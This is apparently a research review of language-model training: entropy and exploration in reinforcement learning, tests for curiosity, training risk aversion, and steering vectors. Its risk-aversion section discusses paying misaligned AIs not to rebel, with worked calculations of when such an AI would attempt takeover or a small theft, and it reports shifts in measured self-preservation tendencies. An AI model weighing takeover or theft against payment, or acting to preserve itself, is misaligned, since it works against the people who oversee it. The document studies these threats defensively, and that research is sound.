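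The 2.6-point advantage on the AIME amounts to less than one question, since the test has only 30. Across the five maths tests, the two runs score almost the same. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that high entropy improves maths performance, but it does show that a model can improve a great deal while keeping most of its entropy. The last two rows support this, because their final entropies differ by a factor of about 60 while their maths scores differ by less than half a point.

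Entropy did affect performance outside maths. The run with steady entropy scored half as well on coding as the ordinary run, and during training, higher entropy went with lower coding scores (a rank correlation of −0.89). This may be partly because one bad token can break a program. On IF-Eval, higher entropy went with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.63). A designer who checked only maths would miss both effects and conclude that entropy could be changed without affecting competence.

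Entropy matters more when a model has many attempts at a problem. Given 64 attempts at each maths question, the model answered an average of 73.8% of questions correctly at least once with steady entropy, compared with 71.3% with ordinary training. Ordinary training also made the model overconfident, and pushing entropy even lower increased this overconfidence. Lower entropy can therefore change a model's confidence as well as the variety of its answers.

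### The effect of the training algorithm

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding errors caused part of the fall in entropy. GRPO and similar algorithms limit how far a token's probability can move before the model writes new answers. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allows increases of up to 28% but keeps the 20% limit on decreases, which gives rare tokens more room to grow and should protect entropy.

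Common training software stores some of the numbers in this calculation with only 16 bits. Petrenko and colleagues proved that, on average, the rounding makes increases look larger than they are. Training therefore hits the upper limit too early, and rare but useful tokens stop gaining probability. The error changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when the researchers removed it and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

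They compared several algorithms on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by writing code that operates a set of apps, and on the AIME. These are average results from three runs each with Qwen-3-32B:

| Algorithm | AppWorld, harder tasks | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| DAPO | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
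| RLOO | 61% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper limit during training to bring entropy back towards its starting value, though here entropy ended well above that value. RLOO trains only on answers that the current version of the model has just written, so it does not need the limits.

On AppWorld, GRPO lost the most entropy and scored lowest, but RLOO scored highest despite also losing entropy. On the AIME, the algorithms that raised entropy most had the lowest scores. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than entropy at the end. They found that runs with more entropy during training tended to score higher, more clearly on AppWorld than on the AIME. They suggest that AppWorld requires a model to discover new skills, whereas the Qwen-3 models may already have had so much maths training that they had little left to discover.

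They also tested whether the effects of low entropy carried over to a new task. They trained copies of Qwen-3-8B on the AIME and then on AppWorld, and trained other copies in the opposite order. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task significantly worse than models that had kept their entropy, a difference that testing on the first task alone would not have revealed.

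These experiments suggest that the trade-off is a side effect of applying the usual algorithms to models that already favour the right answers. It is regular enough to predict a training run, but changing the algorithm can break it. The starting model also matters. Petrenko and colleagues found the reverse of their usual pattern on an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, where RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly and the entropy of a close relative of GRPO did not. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

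### A bonus for surprising answers

High entropy makes a model's answers more varied but does not favour the useful variations. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is highest at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high. The paper proposes giving extra credit during training to tokens the model was uncertain about. When Jin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, entropy collapsed even further than with ordinary GRPO, though average maths accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.5%.

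Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, rewarded whole answers that the model found surprising. They call the method curiosity-driven exploration. The surprise, B, is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in an answer, so an answer made of likely tokens scores close to zero. The training reward is

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

where r is the reward for being right or wrong, ω is the weight of the bonus, α scales the surprise and κ sets the cap. With κ at 4, for example, the bonus before weighting can never exceed a quarter of the main reward, so the model cannot earn more by writing surprising nonsense than by being right.

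Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω and α are both 1. A familiar answer with a surprise of 0.1 gets 1.1 if right and −0.9 if wrong. An unusual answer with a surprise of 0.5 reaches the cap and gets 1.25 if right and −0.75 if wrong. Unexpected successes therefore get the largest reward, and confident mistakes get the largest penalty. A plain entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because entropy at a given point is the same whichever token the model chooses.

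Dai and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base, measuring competence as average accuracy on four maths tests. The bonus raised it from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. These gains depended on turning the bonus down during training. When its weight stayed constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then removed it abruptly.

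Another version gave the model several networks that estimated how good an answer was likely to be, and rewarded answers on which they disagreed. Their disagreement shrank during training, much as a novelty bonus fades in places a game-playing agent has already visited. Average accuracy was 48.6% with 16 estimates, compared with 46.5% for the same algorithm with neither change.

The curiosity bonus improved learning and then had to be removed, as with many game-playing agents. The experiment was not designed to produce a model that stays curious, and maths tests cannot show whether the finished model investigates anything more readily.

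### Testing whether a model acts to learn

A bandit problem can test for curiosity more directly if the experimenter separates curiosity from skill. Exploring often increases the total reward, so a language model that tries an unknown arm too rarely may be planning badly rather than lacking curiosity.

The last pull removes this ambiguity. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the unknown arm gives 0.5 on average. The model can't use anything it learns from this pull to earn more reward, so a risk-neutral model without curiosity should be indifferent between the arms. A consistent preference for the unknown arm would be evidence of curiosity, once the experimenter had ruled out a preference for risk or for a particular label. Changing the temperature would not create such a preference in an indifferent model.

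*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test. The model chooses between actions that are about equally useful for its task, but one is more informative. A curious system should prefer the more informative action, and that preference should disappear when the experimenter turns off whatever part of the system rewards learning. An ordinary language model has no separate part to turn off, so only the first half of the test applies to it.

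Language-model agents show a different weakness in more open-ended tests. Engländer and colleagues (2026), as cited by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that agents discover useful information in their environment but fail to act on it. This suggests that more varied actions would not be enough to make agents investigate well. It is less clear that the agents lack curiosity, since they may have failed to see why the information mattered, which would be a problem of competence.

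### The argument that sampling is not curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents explore randomly and that researchers should stop calling this curiosity. Schmidhuber, an early proponent of prediction-error rewards, co-wrote the paper. They start from the fact that a deployed model's weights are fixed. Raising the temperature, generating many answers and choosing the best, or searching through a tree of possible answers changes how people use the model's predictions, but not the function that turns a text into predictions.

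They set four conditions for a curious agent and a fifth for one whose curiosity is open-ended:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
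5. The agent decides for itself what is worth investigating.

An agent studying a new material could generate many varied hypotheses and test them in any order, which Amayuelas and colleagues would call random exploration. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

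By this standard, Dai and colleagues' method fails the first condition, because its surprise bonus measures how unusual the model's answer is rather than how the world responds. Agents that store notes on past failures don't choose actions to improve their predictions. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs, fail the fifth condition because people set their goals.

Some systems come closer, such as WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves. It revises them after each round of observations and seeks out events that they predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues count it as an example of the first four conditions, although its language model's weights never change.

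### Learning within the context window

The main objection is that language models already learn from what they read, through in-context learning. A model that sees several results from an experiment often predicts the next one better, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that it does not by itself make an agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context window.

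Fixed weights alone are a weak argument that a model cannot explore. The best strategy for a bandit problem is a fixed rule that chooses the next arm from the history of pulls, and an agent that follows it explores exactly as much as it should. Whether a model explores depends on whether its rule favours informative actions, which is the third condition.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) investigated whether in-context learning could provide the missing motive to explore. They kept a pretrained prediction model fixed and used it to reward a separate policy for gathering useful observations. One of their rewards compares how well the model predicts later observations with and without the current observation in its context.

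The unknown arm in the earlier bandit problem either always returns 1 or always returns 0, and before the first pull the model assigns each result a probability of 50%. If the policy pulls the arm twice, the model assigns the second result a probability of 100% when the first is visible and 50% when it is hidden. The reward for the first pull is therefore ln(1) − ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Pulling an arm that returns 1 or 0 at random each time earns no reward, because seeing one result does not help to predict the next. The reward therefore avoids the noisy-television problem, unlike a reward for surprise alone.

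Elmoznino and colleagues proved that rewards of this kind can approach the true information gain when the result of an action does not depend on the current state of the environment, as in bandits and many simple experiments. In controlled tests, the method trained policies that explored optimally.

They also proved that no reward calculated from a limited number of such predictions can measure information gain without bias in every environment where actions change what happens next. For example, seeing which room it is in helps an agent predict which room it will enter next, even if it already knows the whole map. The reward would count this as learning. Both proofs assume a model that updates its predictions perfectly.

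In-context learning can therefore support more curious behavior than the phrase "sampling from a fixed distribution" suggests, but someone still has to train a policy to use it. The fourth condition seems less important for a disposition, because an agent that chose its experiments well and then forgot the results would still show curiosity in its choices. For agents that edit files or operate software, the harder problem is that almost every action changes the state of the environment, and Elmoznino and colleagues' guarantee does not apply in that case.

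## Training language models to be more or less risk-averse

Language models have no built-in risk setting, so developers who want a risk-averse model have to train it to be one. The main argument for doing so comes from Forethought's proposal, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. The proposal concerns AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

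### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose a misaligned AI believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the world and will get nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only if people offer it more than half the resources it could seize, which nobody could credibly promise.

A risk-averse AI would settle for far less. Take a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, and add 1 to its utility so that having nothing is worth 0 and unlimited wealth is worth 1. (Adding a constant does not affect its choices.) An attempt at takeover is then worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate when

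0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x reaches about 394 dollars. If the AI thought payment was 90% likely, 82 dollars would be enough. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful takeover, no sum would be enough. Forethought calculates that 394 dollars amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year.

Developers have to avoid too much risk aversion as well as too little, because a very risk-averse AI may prefer a small theft that is almost certain to succeed. Suppose the same AI could steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, the expected utility is 0.09 for the theft and 0.50 for the offer of 394 dollars, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, it is 0.63 for the theft and 0.51 for the offer, so the AI steals.

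The AI would be cautious only with its own resources. A fund that wanted risk-neutral trades with clients' money could design the AI's pay to reward them, as hedge funds do with human traders. The flattening utility curve also need not make a rich AI lazy, because the curve describes only how the AI ranks gambles, not how hard it will work for another dollar. These arguments suggest that risk aversion need not reduce usefulness, but only experiments can show whether trained models behave this way.

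The main objection is that developers can train a model only on small gambles. They cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, and a model that turns down risky bets for 100 dollars might still accept one for the universe. Forethought calls this a serious concern and gives several replies. Developers could train on prizes below 1,000 dollars and test on prizes up to 100,000. The CARA formula is simple, which may make it easier for a model to extend to new cases. An AI would not have to follow it exactly, since a loose preference for likely, modest pay would give some protection. Finally, risk-averse AIs could do valuable safety research before any of them had a serious chance of taking over.

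The last two replies seem stronger than the first, because a hundredfold increase in prizes is weak evidence of how an AI would choose if it believed it could really seize power. And an AI almost certain of success would rebel whatever its attitude to risk. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that paying off weaker AIs would remove the "warning shots" of failed rebellions, so the first attempt would come when nobody could stop it. The response was that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment would provide similar evidence without the damage.

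### From small prizes to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how far risk aversion carries over to larger stakes. They built a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, and used it mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained the model on gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test the model could "cooperate", for a higher chance of a modest payoff, or "rebel", for a lower chance of a vast one.

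They compared four methods:

- Worked examples. The model trained on 1,000 answers that calculated the CARA utility of each option and chose the best.
- Tie training. This was the same, except that 300 of the questions had two or three options that were exactly as good as each other.
- Preference pairs. The model trained on 600 pairs of answers to make the risk-averse answer in each pair more likely and the risk-neutral one less likely.
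- Activation steering. The researchers used a steering vector instead of changing the weights.

The paper exists as a preprint from July 2026 and in a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, and the figures differ. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B cooperated when the stakes were astronomical:

| Method | July 2026 preprint | ICML version |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 2.45% |
| Worked examples | about 70% | about 65% |
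| Tie training | about 70% | about 67% |
| Preference pairs | 52% | about 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | poor on Qwen, no figure in the abstract |

The untrained model almost always gambled, which fits Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 8B is close to risk-neutral at every stake they tried. Zhang and colleagues got similar effects with smaller and larger Qwen models, a Gemma model from Google and a Llama model from Meta. Steering was the least reliable method. The ICML version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that steering worked poorly on Gemma too, but better on Llama.

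The ICML version also reports no significant loss on MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The exam doesn't penalize wrong answers, so risk attitude should have little effect on the score. The learned risk aversion partly carried over to gambles over hours of computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

These results show that training on small gambles can change choices about enormous ones, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, such training falls well short of a dependable safeguard. If a model cooperated 70% of the time and each choice was independent, it would cooperate ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Models were much better at recognizing the right answer than at producing it. A separate model, trained to score answers, ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs.

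The astronomical gambles also can't show whether a model has learned the intended degree of risk aversion. At those stakes, both prizes are close to the ceiling of the CARA utility function, so the best option is usually the one more likely to pay. A model that always chose the likelier prize would therefore score well without weighing the amounts. To distinguish this rule from moderate risk aversion, researchers have to include gambles that a risk-averse agent should accept.

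### Training a risk-averse character

Dhoot and colleagues included such gambles in their tests. They also used a different kind of training, called character training, in which a model learns to behave as a written first-person description says. They call the description a constitution. Their method works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, answers an open-ended question about a risky decision.
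2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
3. Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher favoured more than the student did, and less likely to write the others.

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the training signal is ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −0.69. The student is never given the constitution, so it has to learn to act as if it had been.

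The training used 960 questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for one with higher pay and less security. None offered a menu of gambles with numerical odds, the format RiskAverseOOD uses. The constitution describes an agent that is risk-averse but not timid, with a CARA coefficient of 0.01, and that is cautious only with its own resources. It also says developers may change the coefficient. But the gamble tests all used 0.01 as the target, so they can't show whether a trained model would switch to another value on request.

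The researchers wrote twelve versions of the constitution. These contained zero, two or four worked gambles, came with or without a list of sample utilities, and used either statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") or procedures that began with phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". The researchers trained a separate student on each version for each of four models. The table gives the average rate of cooperation on RiskAverseOOD's medium, high and astronomical stakes:

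| Model | Before training | Weakest of 12 students | Strongest of 12 students | Strongest student's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 45% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 29% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 65% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 45% | 91% | 88% |

All four models behaved in a risk-averse way when the constitution was in the prompt, so the Qwen models were capable of this behaviour. Training made it persist without the prompt much more successfully in Gemma than in Qwen. The Qwen students improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma students hardly changed over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply.

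The cause of this difference is unclear, but the training method may be partly responsible. The researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In the Qwen models, these additions reached the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, in only 16 layers. Nobody has tested whether reaching more layers would help.

Statements of identity worked better than procedures on all four models. On Gemma-4-31B, the strongest student had learned from statements of identity and the weakest from procedures. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" describes the model's character, whereas a procedure applies only to particular kinds of situations. Adding worked gambles usually made the training less effective.

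For Gemma-4-31B at least, the same method can move risk attitude a long way in either direction. A constitution for a risk-seeking character cut the model's rate of cooperation from 14% to 3% and raised its agreement with risk-seeking statements from 51% to 96%.

Dhoot and colleagues retrained the same four models with three of the earlier methods, and no method was best on all of them. Tie training brought Gemma-4-31B to 89%, almost level with its strongest character-trained student. Worked examples left Qwen3.8-27B at 19%, where it had started, although the same recipe had worked well on the older and smaller Qwen3-8B. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because it compares the best of twelve students with a single run of each of the other methods.

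### The same choices in other formats

A model might learn to recognize a menu of gambles and choose cautiously from it without becoming more risk-averse in general. Dhoot and colleagues therefore wrote tests in formats that none of the models had trained on. One embedded the choice in a larger task, and another required the model to act by calling a software tool. A third described the odds in words such as "likely", and a fourth had the model divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble.

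A fifth test checked for overcaution. It offered gambles that an agent with a coefficient of 0.01 should accept but one with a coefficient of 0.1 should refuse. The table compares the student that did best on RiskAverseOOD with the best of the three other methods:

| Model | Strongest student, four new formats | Best other method, four new formats | Strongest student, accepts good gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
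| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 57% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77% | 85% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 83% | 0% |

The two Qwen students did far better here than on the original menus, where they had cooperated only 54% and 39% of the time, possibly because the original prompt told models to think briefly and return only an option's label. The new tests had no such instruction. The constitution tells the model to write out its calculation before choosing, and on the budget test the Qwen students typically wrote 2,000 to 4,000 tokens before answering. If the prompt explains the difference, the students had learned a way of deciding that works only when they have room to calculate.

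Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem. Its strongest student made the intended choice every time in the first three new formats. But it refused every good gamble in the fifth test, and in the budget test it never put any money into the gamble, although the ideal share ranged from 8% to 69%. Its typical answer to the budget question was two tokens long, so it wasn't working anything out. Its perfect scores on the first three formats are weak evidence of the intended attitude, because a model that always took the safer option would probably get them too.

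With the constitution in its prompt, the untrained Gemma-4-31B did not show this effect and accepted every good gamble in the fifth test. The student still accepted many reasonable risks on the original menus, where it chose correctly in 62% of the questions designed to catch overcaution, down from 82% before training. Its excessive caution depended heavily on how the choice was presented. A developer who tested the student only at higher and higher stakes would have seen its best results and missed this caution.

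The models trained on worked examples failed differently. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu and asked them to divide the budget, the Qwen models trained this way typically answered in nine tokens and put everything into the gamble. They seem to have learned only how to answer questions that come with a menu.

Transfer to other resources was also uneven. The strongest Gemma-4-31B student's rate of CARA-optimal choices rose from 23% to 81% for hours of computing time, stayed at 15% for lives saved, and rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money. RiskAverseOOD counts this last result as a failure to generalize, but under the constitution the model should follow the user's attitude to risk instead of its own, and these questions did not specify that attitude. Tie training raised the rate for a user's money to 81%, but more transfer is not always desirable, because it gives worse results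 for a user who wants the highest average return.

### Effects on ability and patience

Character training barely changed average scores on MMLU-Redux. Dhoot and colleagues also used 200 questions from GPQA, a harder science exam, where the twelve students' average rose for three models. On Gemma-4-12B it rose from 28% to about 44%. Two further comparison characters, one risk-neutral and one a keeper of a small-town mineral collection who never mentions risk, produced gains of about the same size, so the improvement did not come from risk aversion. The researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong, so scores may have risen because the models answered in the required format more often.

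Qwen3.5-9B was the exception: its average on GPQA fell from 42% to 39%, and one student scored 32%. With 200 questions, the change in the average could be due to chance, but the test is worth repeating for that student. Both exams consist of short-answer factual or scientific questions, so they can't measure whether a risk-averse model would do worse at a long task, such as writing software, that required choosing between a safe approach and a more promising one.

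Patience clearly changed. The researchers asked 1,000 questions offering a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The table shows how often each model chose the immediate reward:

| Model | Before training | Average of 12 risk-averse students | Risk-neutral character | Mineral collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 28% | 53% |
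| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 6% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 4% | 6% |

The risk-averse students became less patient on all four models. On the Qwen models, the mineral collector's impatience rose about half as much, so some of the change there probably came from character training in general. On the Gemma models, nearly all of the change depended on the risk-averse content.

Part of the loss of patience may follow from the target itself. An agent with a CARA coefficient of 0.01 values 1,000 dollars almost exactly as much as 2,000, so it would take 1,000 dollars now over 2,000 later if it thought there was even a 1% chance that the later payment would never arrive. A designer might avoid this by choosing a smaller coefficient, but no one has yet tried that with character training. The loss of patience could also matter for curiosity, because a less patient agent has less reason to explore,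 but none of these tests measured exploration.

Other traits changed less consistently. Power-seeking changed only slightly. The tendency to choose self-preservation rose from 48% to 64% on Qwen3.5-9B and fell from 79% to 73% on Gemma-4-31B. Character training also weakened both Qwen models' preferences between people, places and things, but training on the comparison characters had the same effect.

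### Caution as a side effect of other training

Developers can also change a model's risk attitude without meaning to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned five older models to be harmless, helpful and honest, using 178 pairs of good and bad answers to users' requests. The models became more risk-averse. Across the five, a 10% rise in scores on questions about these three qualities went with a 2 to 8% fall in risk-taking.

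The effect was largest on Mistral-7B, which started with the fewest safeguards. In one test, the model could stake any part of 10 dollars on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Its average stake was 5.65 dollars before training and 1.05 dollars after. With 100 dollars available, its average stake fell from about 59 dollars to nothing. Some of the harmlessness examples contained the word "risk", but training on helpfulness or honesty examples alone, which did not contain it, also made the model more cautious.

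Ouyang and colleagues then told the models which attitude to risk to adopt. A version of Mistral trained only to be harmless staked 9 dollars when told to love risk and 10 cents when told to avoid it. The version trained on all three qualities barely responded to these instructions. It staked nothing in either case, and in a more realistic choice between shares and government bonds, it invested nearly the same amount in shares whichever attitude it was told to adopt.

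Most of the models' scores on a set of reasoning questions changed little. GPT-4o went from 83% to 79% and Mistral from 29% to 25%. But Mistral's score on judging the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%. A model that stakes nothing whatever the instruction says may have become extremely cautious or worse at using instructions. The Mistral results are therefore weaker evidence of a change in attitude alone than the stakes suggest.

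The shift could also affect tasks that don't involve the model's own money. When Ouyang and colleagues used the models to predict companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, light to moderate alignment training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate. Heavier training made the models underestimate what companies planned to invest. If a cautious model gives pessimistic forecasts, its risk attitude has affected its beliefs, although expected utility theory treats the two as separate.

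These experiments don't establish that good conduct itself causes caution, because almost any fine-tuning may change risk attitude somewhat. In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, training Gemma-4-12B to be a mineral collector raised its rate of cooperation from 10% to 22%. A study of alignment training therefore needs a comparison with training on unrelated material.

### How trained models describe themselves

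One way to check whether a model has acquired a general attitude is to ask it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models can also be trained in the opposite direction. According to Forethought, one pass through 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. The examples did not contain that self-description, so the model had connected its new choices with a broader trait.

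A model's description of its own risk attitude is a poor substitute for measuring its choices, because the two do not always match after training. Tie training raised Gemma-4-31B's rate of cooperation from 14% to 89%, but raised its agreement with risk-averse statements about itself only from 51% to 53%. Character training had the opposite result on Qwen3.8-27B. Students trained on statements of identity agreed with at least 93% of the risk-averse statements, up from 53%, but none cooperated more than 39% of the time on the original menus.

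### Does trained character carry over?

Evidence from other kinds of character training is also mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behaviour. But training on situations that closely resembled the test raised scores on that test without improving results in separate audits.

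Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the team's experience, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since one reports methods that worked in particular experiments and the other describes what often happens in practice. Kutasov and colleagues' results and the Qwen students' success in unfamiliar formats both support the idea that teaching reasons and values transfers better than drilling the right answers. But after Gemma-4-31B learned from the same kind of constitution, it refused every good gamble in one of those formats. A constitution that explains the intended attitude does not guarantee that the model will learn it, even when the model can follow the constitution well from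 its prompt.

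## Steering dispositions through a model's internal activations

A steering vector acts only while the model runs and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change its weights, so a user can turn a trait up, down or off between replies. The vector's strength is the closest thing a language model has to an exploration coefficient.

### How to make and apply a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition:

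1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as the same question answered once with a risky option and once with a safe one.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the texts that show the trait, and subtract the average for the texts that don't. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. When the model answers a new question, multiply the vector by a strength, α, and add it to the activations, h, at that layer:

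h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of several thousand. If they average (3, 1) on the risky answers and (1, 2) on the safe ones, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5), which the later layers then process. A negative strength shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

The best layer to steer differs between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering worked best between about a third and a half of the way through the layers in three of the models, and about two-thirds of the way through in the fourth, Qwen2.5.

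### Why vectors at right angles can still interfere

In the simplest picture of two independent traits, their vectors are at right angles, so steering along one doesn't move the activations in the direction of the other. Researchers compare the vectors' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

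This does not guarantee separate effects on behaviour, because later layers may compute a trait along a different direction from the one found by averaging. Suppose the vector for risk-seeking is (1, 0) and the vector for confidence is (0, 1), but later layers compute the model's stated confidence as half the first activation plus the second. Adding the risk vector at a strength of 2 then raises stated confidence by 1. Later layers also combine activations nonlinearly, so adding the same vector can have different effects on different inputs.

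Raj tested how much the angle matters by steering one behaviour and measuring another, for every pair of behaviours at seven depths in each model. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine of the angle had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect on the other behaviour. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. The angle therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect and barely predicts its size.

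Forcing the vectors apart does not make the traits independent either. When Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this with vectors for the Big Five personality traits in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steering one trait still changed the others, and the intended effect sometimes became weaker.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that personality traits have approximately orthogonal directions, which researchers can add and subtract. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that reduces interference by accounting for the vectors already applied when creating each new one. Such methods may be good enough to adjust a chatbot's tone, but researchers can tell whether other traits have changed only by measuring them.

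### Finding a risk vector in the model's own choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a vector from a model's own choices between gambles. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Every gamble could pay 0, 50 or 100 dollars, and only the probabilities varied:

1. The model chose between two gambles.
2. The researchers kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random new one.
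3. The model chose again, with no record of its earlier choices, and so on for 3,000 choices.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates a distribution from a long series of linked samples. Suppose the model picks one gamble over another 75% of the time, or three times as often as the reverse. In the long run, the first gamble will appear in the chain three times as often as the second. How often each kind of gamble appears therefore estimates how strongly the model prefers it, without assuming any particular utility function.

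The researchers next asked the model to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict the estimated appeal from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering vector.

They compared this vector with two others. For the first, they asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble, then ran the same regression on those prices instead of the choices. The second was an ordinary contrastive vector, made from 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble" and 19 such as "certainty" and "caution".

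The first test used four choices. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. The vectors from choices and from prices made the model more risk-seeking at positive strengths and more risk-averse at negative ones, while the vector from words had little effect.

This result probably overstates how well the method would work on new gambles, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same four choices. The gamble is option A in the paper's sample prompt, so a vector that merely favoured the letter A could look like a risk-seeking vector. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, none of the vectors had much effect on choices, because the model already took the gamble every time.

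The second test asked the model to rate the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, from 1 to 7. All of the vectors came from tasks without such ratings, so this is a test of transfer. One can gauge the differences between methods by dividing the reported t-statistics by the square root of 150, which gives the average difference in standard deviations:

| Comparison of effects on risk ratings | Positive steering | Negative steering |
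|---|---|---|
| Vector from choices, advantage over vector from prices | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Vector from choices, advantage over vector from words | 7.3 | 0.9 |

These figures measure how consistent each advantage was across the activities, not how many points the ratings moved. The vector from choices did best under both positive and negative steering, but it barely beat the vector from prices under positive steering. The vector from words, which hardly affected choices, beat the vector from prices under negative steering.

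In the last test, the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". Its completions more often included phrases such as "slightly risky" or "a minor offense" with positive steering, and were more disapproving with negative steering. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with word clouds and examples, which are weaker evidence than the choices and ratings.

The transfer is also limited. The vector derived from choices worked best at layer 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings, and the researchers steered the final layer for text. They therefore showed that the same method works on three tasks, but not that a single setting does. Steering that transfers between modest tasks may also fail on extreme ones, since it was the least reliable method when Zhang and colleagues moved from small stakes to astronomical ones.

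The vector may have changed more than risk attitude. The model's liking for a gamble depends on its average payoff as well as its risk, so the vector may make all gambles look more attractive. A change in riskiness ratings also looks partly like a change in beliefs rather than preferences. The three tests did not measure ability. A useful check would be to offer the model two bets on the same coin flip, one of which pays more whichever way the coin lands.

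### When fine-tuning amounts to one vector

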